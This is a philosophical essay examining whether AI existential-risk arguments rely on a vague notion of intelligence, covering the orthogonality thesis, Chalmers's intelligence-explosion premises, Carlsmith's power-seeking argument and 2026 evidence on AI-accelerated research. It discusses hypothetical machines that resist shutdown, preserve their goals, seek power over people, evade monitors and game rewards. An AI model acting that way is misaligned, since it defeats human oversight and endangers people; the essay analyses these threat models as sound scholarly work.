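This is a better argument than the one from chimpanzees because its evidence comes from machines and it rests partly on things that have already happened, in chess and more recently in research mathematics. If Chen and his colleagues are right that generally intelligent machines already exist, a superintelligence would be a more capable version of something we can study now. But "eventually they will surpass humans" is still a forecast. For any skill that machines haven't yet mastered, we need a reason beyond the word "intelligence"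 to expect the trend to extend to it.

People can sometimes predict a new danger with confidence. Physicists knew years before 1945 that a nuclear explosion might be possible, and they didn't need a better definition of "explosion" to know it. They had found that a uranium atom releases more than one neutron when it splits, and they could calculate that the reaction would grow if, on average, more than one of those neutrons split another atom. For an intelligence explosion, the corresponding quantity would be how much each improvement in a machine's ability to design machines adds to the next improvement. Researchers could try to measure that without first agreeing on what intelligence is, but they would have to measure it in machines.

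## Whether the risk argument uses intelligence in two senses

An argument equivocates when it changes the meaning of its main word partway through, and good measurements of machines can't fix that. The mistake is obvious in the argument that feathers can't be dark because they are light, but it is easier to miss when a word's meaning is loose. *Clarifying Arguments*, a textbook chapter, uses Abraham Lincoln's remark that slaves and slaveholders meant different things by "liberty" as an example. Slaves meant doing as they pleased with themselves and the product of their labor, while slaveholders meant doing as they pleased with other people. Evidence that liberty in the slaves' sense makes a country prosper is no evidence for liberty in the slaveholders' sense. John Stuart Mill wrote in *A System of Logic* that in such cases there is evidence, "but to a different point". "Intelligence" is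 open to the same mistake, because people can apply a cluster word on the basis of different sets of abilities.

### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon think the AI risk argument makes the mistake of using "intelligence" in two senses. They say the premise about control is true of general intelligence, which includes reflecting on one's goals, while the orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at reaching given goals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls their paper one of the few scholarly attempts to make a rigorous case against the argument.

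A defender might answer that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so whatever is true of the instrumental kind is true of a superintelligence too. Müller and Cannon reply that the orthogonality thesis would then cover only some of a superintelligence's abilities, and that its ability to reflect might still rule out some goals.

Suppose instead that both premises are about general intelligence. The orthogonality thesis then implies that a machine could be better than any person at reflecting on goals and still have making paperclips as its only goal. Müller and Cannon find this hard to believe, since even a person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that other things matter more. A defender of the thesis would have to hold that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, wouldn't reflect on them, would never revise them, or wouldn't act on the revised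 goals. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so each of these claims needs a substantial new argument.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the problem is with the premise about control. AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than people but threatens nobody, because it can't represent anything beyond the board. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagined a dangerous chess computer, which calculates that it would win more often with more computing power and a secure electricity supply. It might even calculate that killing everybody is the safest way to win. This computer is dangerous only because it can reason about things other than chess, which Müller and Cannon call widening the frame.

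They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine would need the general's sort of intelligence to escape human control, but if it can consider whether a battle is worth winning, it can presumably also consider whether the war is worth winning.

The last combination, with instrumental intelligence in the premise about control and general intelligence in the orthogonality thesis, would have both faults.

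Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary Go program, AlphaGo+++. People who warn about AI expect such a program to realize that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't expect it to realize that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider this distinction arbitrary.

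They also consider two assumptions that could be added to the argument. The first is that reflecting on goals is impossible because no goal is better than any other. They reply that anyone who believes this should say so and defend it, and that "risk" would then mean only an outcome that is bad by the speaker's own standards. The second is that a machine could know what is right without being moved by it. They allow that this is possible, but ask whether a machine with no motivation at all would threaten anyone. A purely instrumental system could still do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, so they don't conclude that AI is safe.

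### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that both premises need only instrumental intelligence.

He goes through the four ways of saving the orthogonality thesis. He rejects the idea that a superintelligence couldn't reflect on its goals, because by definition it would reason about ethics better than we do. He also rejects the idea that it would revise its goals but not act on the new ones, because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goals, which he thinks may depend on its design, and mainly argues that it would rarely revise them.

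Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Since it hasn't yet changed its goal, it judges each option by how many paperclips would result. Switching would usually mean fewer, so it doesn't switch.

Häggström gives an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to smash the machine and destroy paperclips unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine obeys, the powerful AI will make 10¹⁷ paperclips and look after them forever. The machine obeys because that leads to more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, treat cases like this as counterexamples to a strong version of the thesis, on which almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal in every environment. They don't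 refute a weaker version, on which the two are compatible in some environment.

Even when the machine gives up its goal, all its reasoning serves that goal. Häggström therefore sees no kind of intelligence that isn't instrumental.

His answer about AlphaGo+++ is that "accessible" is ambiguous. If it means that the program can consider a thought, then every thought on the list is accessible to a superintelligence. If it means that the program would accept the thought, greater intelligence can make some thoughts less accessible, such as the thought that the moon consists of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", and keeping a promise leads to the same number of wins as breaking it, then the claim that keeping it is better is also false.

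But Müller and Cannon presumably mean better in itself, not better for winning at Go. Häggström says moral truth would change the machine's behavior only if three things held: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts that all three hold, but admits that if they did, most of his argument would fail. He also admits that his assumption of a stable final goal is somewhat circular.

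The Tall Order might not protect us even if it holds. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence would have reason to replace us with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram. If we are unsure whether the Tall Order holds, the chance that it does lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it. If you think there is a 40 percent chance that it holds and would keep us safe, and that otherwise there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe is 6 percent.

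### Where reflection leads

Müller and Cannon's premise that superintelligent AI "would" be out of control is stronger than the argument requires, because there is a risk even if it only "could" be.

People do revise their goals, but they also reflect and keep the ones they have. Andrew Wiles spent years trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, Buddhist monks spend their lives seeking enlightenment, and Hitler pursued conquest and genocide for decades. Even if reflection rules out some goals, it need not lead everyone to the same goal. A Chinese nationalist and an American nationalist could both become much wiser without changing sides. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the idea that reflection may be able to settle on any of several goals, more than the single goal of the Tall Order but fewer than the orthogonality thesis permits. If so, designers would have to give a machine a starting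 goal close to one of the good ones.

Some apparent changes of goal are discoveries about what we already wanted. Someone who gives up chocolate after reading about its fat content may always have cared more about being thin. But Bostrom points out that people also willingly change their final goals. A couple may decide to have a child, expecting to love the child for its own sake, even though they don't particularly like children now.

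AlphaGo+++ might see the list of thoughts as you would if all of humanity, including your own children, would be tortured forever unless White won a certain game of Go. In this scenario, everyone you can see is an unconscious simulation. Bribing the player with the black stones would seem sensible, and the suggestion that some things matter more than this game would seem absurd. You could still reflect, but in light of what you cared about.

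AIXI is a harder case for Müller and Cannon. It is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. The agent learns about its environment and maximizes whatever reward its designers specify. Müller and Cannon say that such systems cannot revise their rewards. But AIXI isn't limited to a task like chess, and it would consider its own electricity supply if that affected its reward. If an agent like this could escape human control, then an agent can have a wide frame without being able to revise its final goals, and the charge of equivocation fails.

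### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), says that Müller and Cannon misread the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals but not from moral reasoning. On this reading, a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world without wanting to act on their conclusions.

Many philosophers think that moral judgment motivates by itself. In a 2020 survey, 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward objective moral truths, and 41 percent toward the view that anyone who judges an act right has some motive to do it. Dung replies that this second view is about what counts as a moral judgment. Its supporters know that someone could teach moral philosophy brilliantly and be unmoved by it, and the strictest of them say only that such a person isn't sincerely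 judging anything to be right. As Dung remarks, it "is not comforting" that, on their view, a machine that called killing wrong and then turned everybody into paperclips would not have made a genuine moral judgment.

Others have attacked Häggström's claim that a machine would protect its goal. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent who abandons a goal never thereby fails to take the means to a goal it has. In an example from the debate, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she works toward the goal on the first day and no longer has it on the second. They argue that she therefore never fails to pursue a goal she has.

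Critics answer that Marian is irrational not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is giving up something she needs to get one. This seems right if she wants the wall to be blue, but wrong if she only wants to act on whatever goal she has at the time.

A machine could judge future results by the goal it has now or by the goal it will have then. Suppose it makes ten paperclips today, and can either make ten more tomorrow or switch goals tonight and bake ten cakes. If it judges both days by today's goal, keeping the goal scores 20 and switching scores 10. If it judges each day by that day's goal, both options score 20. Two machines could be equally good at predicting and planning but differ in this respect, so intelligence alone doesn't determine whether a machine protects its goal.

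In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that instrumental rationality creates some bias toward keeping one's desires, even if they are chosen at random. In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan accepts that an AI might keep its goals for other reasons even if rationality doesn't require it to, so Häggström's prediction could still be right.

### Abilities and motives

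Häggström is too quick to say that a superintelligence must, by definition, be able to reflect on its goals. Bostrom's definition requires excellence in "virtually all" domains, and a cluster concept doesn't require any particular ability. A machine could therefore be unable to reflect on its goals and still count as superintelligent. How likely such a machine is depends on whether this ability improves as the others do.

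The ability to reason about goals probably does improve with other cognitive abilities. To discuss whether a goal is worthwhile, a machine has to understand language, follow arguments and foresee consequences. Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a more capable model will probably write better about ethics too. But these correlations between test scores concern abilities rather than motives. How often a machine questions its goals unprompted is a matter of habit, and what it does with the answer depends on its motives.

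Goals also can't be compared the way we compare abilities. Häggström notes that intelligence has many dimensions, and counts an agent as more intelligent if it improves on at least one and gets worse on none. This test, called domination, works for skills but not for goals, because wanting paperclips is neither a higher nor a lower score than wanting cakes.

Abilities and motives could still go together. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because intelligence evolved to serve an organism's needs, so what an animal learns depends on what it values. This is plausible for animals, but evolution also gave them motives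 for fighting and deceiving one another, so the values that come with intelligence need not be good.

The evidence from machines supports the opposite view. Dung observes that developers can train a system to maximize almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some video game programs have learned to go in circles collecting rewards instead of playing as their designers intended. But these programs have narrow abilities, and Dung leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce a system that can handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

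Even a fairly strong correlation would leave many exceptions. Suppose that, among possible machines, ability and concern for people follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5. Machines two standard deviations above the mean in ability would average one standard deviation above the mean in concern, but about one in eight of them would still be less concerned than the average machine. The correlation would also be consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

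A definition wouldn't settle the matter either. If "intelligent" means, in part, caring about the right things, the paperclip machine isn't intelligent, but we still have to ask whether a machine could have all the other abilities without caring. If it means only skill at reaching goals, which Armstrong would rather call "efficiency" (*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, 2013), we have to ask whether that skill tends to bring particular goals with it. Researchers could test this by training similar systems toward different goals and seeing which goals last as the systems become more capable.

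## Stating the risk argument without the word intelligence

People may do better to drop the word "intelligent" and argue about the factual question if that question stays the same whichever definition they adopt. Dropping the word also lets them see how much of the dispute about AI risk was only about its definition.

### Barring a disputed word

Yudkowsky recommends this technique in *Taboo Your Words* (2008). The title comes from a party game in which you have to get your partner to guess a word such as "baseball" without saying it or several related words.

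Yudkowsky's main example is an argument about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. If neither side may say "sound", one says that the tree makes the air vibrate, and the other says that nobody hears it. Each can accept the other's claim, so the disagreement disappears. In other cases, a shared word hides a disagreement. He guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would say they expected artificial intelligence within thirty years, but that their expectations might turn out to be quite different if they had to describe them without the term.

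Chalmers turns this into a procedure in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). You bar the word, then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about. The sentence has to be part of the original dispute, which means roughly that reasonable people who came to agree about it would also agree about the original claim. If you find such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about the world. For instance, people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer usually also disagree about what the defendant did. If you can't find one, the dispute was probably about the word. Two people who agree about Pluto's size and orbit may have nothing left to argue about once neither can say "planet".

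Chalmers allows that a claim may have content even if it can't be restated without the disputed word. If a language had only one moral word, "good", barring it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. He thinks such cases are rare in English, and "intelligence" is unlikely to be one, because we have many words for particular mental abilities.

Suppose a critic and a defender of the risk argument can no longer use the word "intelligent". They can still disagree about whether a machine will soon design AI systems better than any team of people can, whether it could copy itself onto computers that its owners don't control, and whether people could then shut it down. If they agreed on all three questions, they would have little left to argue about. So the dispute about AI risk isn't merely verbal, and a critic can't settle it by pointing out that nobody has defined intelligence.

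Chalmers suggests replacing an ambiguous word with two numbered ones. Following the two senses that Müller and Cannon distinguish, "intelligence₁" could include reflecting on one's goals, and "intelligence₂" could mean only skill at reaching them. Defenders of the risk argument would then have to say which sense each premise uses.

### Chalmers's two premises

Chalmers had already removed the word from his own argument in 2010, in a part of *The Singularity* called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". He replaces intelligence with two abilities, G and H. G amplifies itself, because systems with more of it can create systems with even more. Programming might be an example. (This G is not the general factor that psychologists look for in test scores.) H is an ability that people care about, such as doing science, creating weapons or taking over the world.

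He gives every system a positive number for each ability. He also defines G′, a system's ability to create systems with G. If the best programmer you could build would have a G of 5, your G′ is 5. He then defines two ways in which one ability can follow another:

- G strictly tracks H if, whenever system a has more G than system b, H(a)/H(b) is at least as large as G(a)/G(b). Doubling G then at least doubles H.
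- G loosely tracks H if H passes any level you care to name once G is high enough, however slowly H rises.

The argument's first premise is that we can create a system with more G than we have, and that G strictly tracks G′ in the line of ever-better systems that starts with us. The second premise is that G loosely tracks H in the same systems. The conclusion is that G and H will both far exceed human levels unless something stops the systems from using their abilities.

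Suppose people's programming ability, G, is 1, and the best programmer they can build has a G of 1.1. People's G′ is then 1.1. The new system has 1.1 times as much G as people do, so by strict tracking it has at least 1.1 times as much G′. It can therefore build a system with a G of at least 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21. After n generations G is at least 1.1ⁿ, which eventually exceeds any number, so by loose tracking H does too.

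The gains don't have to continue forever. If each generation improves G by 10 percent, a hundredfold gain in G takes ln 100 / ln 1.1, or about 48.3, generations, so 49 are enough. If it takes a thousandfold gain in G to produce a hundredfold gain in H, 73 are enough. The argument includes no assumption about how long a generation lasts, so 49 generations could take 49 years or 49 weeks.

The reasoning is valid, so a critic has to reject one of the premises or expect something to stop the systems from using their abilities. Chalmers sorts these possibilities into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

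### What could prevent an explosion

Structural obstacles would make the premise about G false. Ability might have an upper limit not far above ours, or people might be unable to build anything better than themselves. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach such a limit. He takes diminishing returns more seriously. If the first generation improves G by 10 percent, the next by 5 percent, the next by 2.5 percent and so on, G will never rise more than about 21 percent above its starting value.

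The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains like this reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument stipulates a minimum gain at every step. The argument therefore avoids that logical error, but whether real machines would achieve the minimum remains open. G could also grow without limit but too slowly to matter. If each generation's gain were 10 percent divided by the generation number (10 percent, 5 percent, 3.3 percent and so on), G would take about 60 billion billion generations to increase a hundredfold.

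Manifestation obstacles keep systems from doing what they could do, even though both premises remain true. A war or an energy shortage might interrupt the process. People might decide not to build such systems, or forbid them, and the systems themselves might not want to build successors. Chalmers thinks that if no explosion happens, the most likely reason is that people or machines don't want one.

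Correlation obstacles would make the premise about H false. For example, skill at programming might keep growing without bringing more skill at solving scientific problems, waging war or making peace. Many of the abilities we care about don't amplify themselves, so we can expect them to grow explosively only if they correlate with an ability that does. A correlation among people is not enough to establish the premise, because the premise is about machines that nobody has built yet.

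Chalmers gives two reasons why the premise requires less than it seems to. First, the correlation has to hold only in some type of system that people or their machines could build, so exceptions in other types of system don't matter. Second, G can correlate with H′, the ability to create systems with H, instead of with H itself. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, couldn't have beaten Kasparov at chess, but they built a machine that did. Similarly, an AI researcher that knew nothing about biology might build a system that excels at it.

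This helps the argument considerably, but it adds two assumptions. Where the correlation between abilities fails, the argument depends on some person or machine wanting the biologist enough to build it. The builders also need a way to tell whether they are succeeding. Deep Blue's programmers could test it by having it play chess, but a machine trying to build a brilliant military strategist couldn't test it in a thousand real wars.

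### Changing the scale

Chalmers also admits that if his original argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure. The same is true of G. For systems with scores of 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on, replacing G with 1 + ln G keeps the order the same but changes the first three scores to 1, 1.095 and 1.191. The first gain is now 9.5 percent and the second is 8.7 percent, so strict tracking fails. After 49 generations, the old score is about 107 and the new one is less than 6.

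He answers that we should consider only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive ones. That is awkward if the aim is to avoid relying on intuitions about intelligence. A better answer is to choose an H that people can describe as a task, such as breaking into a particular computer network. Rescaling the measure can change whether a premise about proportions is true, but it doesn't change whether the forty-ninth system, or any other, can do that task.

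The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised the related worry that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too human-centered. Chalmers replies that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. This is a good reply for H, since a warning about harm to people ought to be about things that matter to them.

But the scale still matters to forecasts. Anyone who has seen three generations of machines and wants to predict the forty-ninth has to assume that gains will stay steady on some scale, and different scales give different predictions.

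### Thorstad on growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach human levels of it. He disputes the claim that it would then keep growing rapidly until machines were far beyond us. Few growth processes behave this way. In 1960, when the world's population was growing faster and faster, one famous model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026.

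One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014 only because companies spent enough on research to offset an 18-fold fall in its productivity. Replacing human researchers with machines would still leave only the harder ideas to find.

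A single bottleneck can also slow everything down. If you make nine tenths of a process instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Building chip factories and power stations takes time, and transistors are already about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad also argues that enormous increases in computing power have brought modest increases in ability. In chess, Go, weather prediction and several other tasks, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose in a straight line. This point is weaker than it looks because it depends on the scale used to measure performance. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, every additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. So when a program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds grow exponentially. Thorstad says that nobody has offered a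 plausible measure that shows exponential improvement, but the odds of winning at chess are such a measure.

Thorstad is more persuasive about Chalmers's evidence for steady gains. Chalmers says that a relatively small advantage in design ability let Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one case, from a time when the easy ideas were still available. He adds that it concerns skill at design, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines. Talking about G instead of intelligence avoids this last objection, as Thorstad acknowledges, but the example then requires Turing's machines to have been good at designing machines, and it isn't obvious that they could design anything.

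### Skill at AI research in 2026

Machines can now do some of this work, so people can look for evidence about G directly. The obvious candidate for G is skill at AI research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

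This is good evidence that AI systems are helping to create better AI systems, which is the first step in the process Chalmers describes. Thorstad's claim is about what happens over many generations, and a year may contain only a few, so this evidence doesn't refute it.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica says the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

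"Twice as fast" also depends on a scale. The published figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the distances between models depend on a choice of curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible trends on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of them. Whether capabilities have accelerated may therefore depend on the measure.

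Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Better methods are only one source of progress, since companies also train models with more computing power. Methods must therefore be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times once she allows for uncertainty about METR's estimate. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labor and computing power matter equally,

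rate of discovery = √(labor × computing power)

With the same computing power, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easy discoveries are now running out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve.

If the model is right, it supports both sides. Researchers have become much faster, and Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But the model also has a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes, because making researchers nine times faster only triples the rate of discovery. To make discoveries nine times faster, computing power would also have to increase ninefold.

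Two experiments suggest that "skill at AI research" covers very different abilities. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and had eight hours to speed up a program that further trains a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

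The other experiment tested whether models could invent a training method by themselves. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how Epoch AI chose a recent human-invented method that the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models then tried to find an innovation that would improve performance as much, and ran experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing time. Their best efforts achieved only 15 percent of the human method's gain. In the full report of the same name, Owen (2026) sums up the early evidence on whether AI can automate AI R&D yet as "No".

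Replacing an older model with a newer one nearly doubled people's speed at one research task, but recent models working alone fell far short of people on a test of invention. That test compared the models with only one human method, and a different one might have given a different result. Still, the test suggests that people at AI companies supply much of the originality. The system that amplifies itself is currently a company of people and models together, so the people could still decide to stop.

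Replacing "research skill" with a number doesn't remove the imprecision. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He calculates that if the code is as good and concise as before, coding agents have at least doubled what a researcher achieves, though some of his colleagues disagree.

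Rapid progress in G also doesn't establish that H has become dangerous. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### A risk argument without an explosion

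The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doesn't rely on an explosion at all in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asks what would happen if people built systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion or military strategy.
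- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model of the world represents fairly accurately what it would gain by having power over people and its surroundings.

AlphaZero isn't such a system, because being good at Go brings little power. A system could have all three properties and still be worse than a child at visual puzzles, because the definition requires superhuman performance only at some important tasks.

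Carlsmith then gives six premises about the years up to 2070, with a probability for each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People will have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still seem attractive to use | 40% |
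| Some of those in use will seek power in such ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 percent. If you think AI progress has since made the first premise certain and keep the other figures, the result is about 8 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

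None of the premises mentions intelligence, a single scale or machines that design better machines. The premise about unintended power-seeking replaces the orthogonality thesis and concerns how hard it is for engineers to give a system the right objectives, not just which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. A critic can reject Carlsmith's figures, but has to say which ones and why. Thorstad's doubts about growth have much less force here, because a system only has to outperform people at certain tasks, and machines have already done that at some intellectual tasks.

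### Loose words and linked abilities

A critic may object that "planning" and "strategic awareness" are as loose as "intelligence". A chess program plans in some sense, and it is unclear how accurate a model of the world has to be to count as "fairly accurate". Yudkowsky warns against replacing a barred word with a newly invented one, and advises describing what people could observe and how the thing works inside. Chalmers recommends barring the new word too if the sides in a dispute may be using it differently.

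Strategic awareness isn't especially difficult to describe without the word "intelligence". You could ask whether a system predicts that its operators will correct any of its mistakes they notice, and whether it takes that into account when it plans. There may still be borderline cases, but both behaviors are much easier to test for than intelligence. Measurement is still hard, though. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

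The claim that abilities go together is harder to avoid than the word "intelligence". Defenders first used it to explain what the word means, and Chalmers's argument uses it as the premise that G tracks H. Carlsmith needs a version of it too, since a system meets his conditions only if it can both plan and understand power. He can appeal to incentives, because people will pay for systems that combine useful abilities, even if nothing in the machines links those abilities.

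The claim is at least narrower than before, since it no longer matters whether a machine that writes well can also see or drive. The claim now depends on whether machines that get better at AI research also get better at a few dangerous things, such as finding flaws in software, deceiving people or evading those who monitor them. Correlations among benchmark scores are only indirect evidence of this, because benchmarks mostly measure abilities that developers want to sell. Researchers would have to measure the dangerous abilities separately in each new model and compare them with its skill at research.

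They would also have to find out how closely the two are linked, because one can rise with the other but too slowly to matter much. Suppose a dangerous ability H equals 1 + ln G. H will eventually pass any level as G grows, so Chalmers's premise is true. But if G starts at 1 and grows by 10 percent each generation, it takes 49 generations to increase a hundredfold, while H takes 1,039.

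## The case for a precise definition

We can't tell whether a dangerous ability keeps pace with research skill or lags far behind it without measuring both. People who fear AI therefore have as much reason as their critics to want something more exact than a cluster concept. Hernandez-Orallo (2017), in *Warning! Intelligence Not Included*, argues that we can't get far discussing the perils of superintelligence until we can measure intelligence. He accepts that intelligence is a collection of behavioral features and that no species sets the standard for it. He wants good instruments rather than an essence, because science, engineering and government all depend on measurement.

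A cluster concept works well for comparing things that differ widely, but regulators often have to judge closer cases. Suppose a law required a license for any "highly intelligent" system. A company and an inspector could both understand the word and still disagree in good faith about whether the law covered a model that was brilliant at programming and poor at visual puzzles. Speed limits are numbers because a law against driving "fast" would have the same problem.

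Forecasters also need numbers. The claim "AI is becoming more intelligent" is consistent with AI surpassing humans next year or in three centuries. To make a forecast that could turn out wrong, they have to pick a quantity, measure it on several dates and predict its value at a later date.

### Carnap's explication

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a concept that works well enough in conversation with one that has exact rules, for some purpose. His example is "fish", which people once applied to almost anything that lived in the sea, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excluded whales. They did so because many more generalizations are true of the narrower group, not because people had been wrong about what "fish" meant.

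Carnap gave four criteria for a good explication:

- It is similar to the old concept, so that people can use it in most of the same cases.
- It has exact rules of use.
- It is fruitful, which for a scientific concept means that it appears in many general laws.
- It is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

A precise definition doesn't have to match the everyday concept closely. On a cold day a metal bench feels colder than a wooden one, although both have the same temperature. Physicists accept this mismatch between "temperature" and "cold" because temperature appears in so many laws.

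On this view, we can judge a definition of intelligence only by how well it serves a purpose, not by whether it is true, and different purposes may call for different definitions. The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject. If you are puzzled about an everyday idea, an exact definition of something else won't help you. That is a real danger here, because a number called "intelligence" may have little to do with what worried people about AI.

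### Legg and Hutter's sum over environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and in 2007 they expressed this definition as a formula. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins each round, and the agent wins both coins if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads more than two thirds of the time, two heads is a better guess, and an intelligent agent would notice this and switch.

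An agent's intelligence is its expected reward in every environment that a computer could simulate, multiplied by a weight and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simpler environments get more weight. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has 1/1,024. The weights add up to no more than 1, which keeps the sum finite even though there are infinitely many environments.

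Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no program can find K in every case. If one could, you could use it to write a short program that searched for something whose shortest program was more than a billion bits long, and printed it. But that thing's shortest program couldn't be more than a billion bits long, because your short program would have just printed it.

The weights also heavily favor simple tasks. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need a program of more than 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few that don't. A program for the rules of chess would probably take more than 1,000 bits on an ordinary computer. If so, even perfect chess would add less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to an agent's score.

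A more serious problem is that K depends on the programming language or, more exactly, on the "reference machine" that runs the programs. Any general-purpose machine can run another's programs through a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to K, which hardly matters when measuring the complexity of long texts. But Legg and Hutter's formula has K in an exponent, so a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

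Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. For any program that chooses actions, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent could. If the program always presses the same button, for example, that machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent presses that button, and never rewards it again once it presses another. AIXI, the ideal agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to the minimum on a different one. Hutter helped invent the measure, but he and Leike conclude that the score is "entirely subjective" unless somebody finds a natural reference machine, and nobody has.

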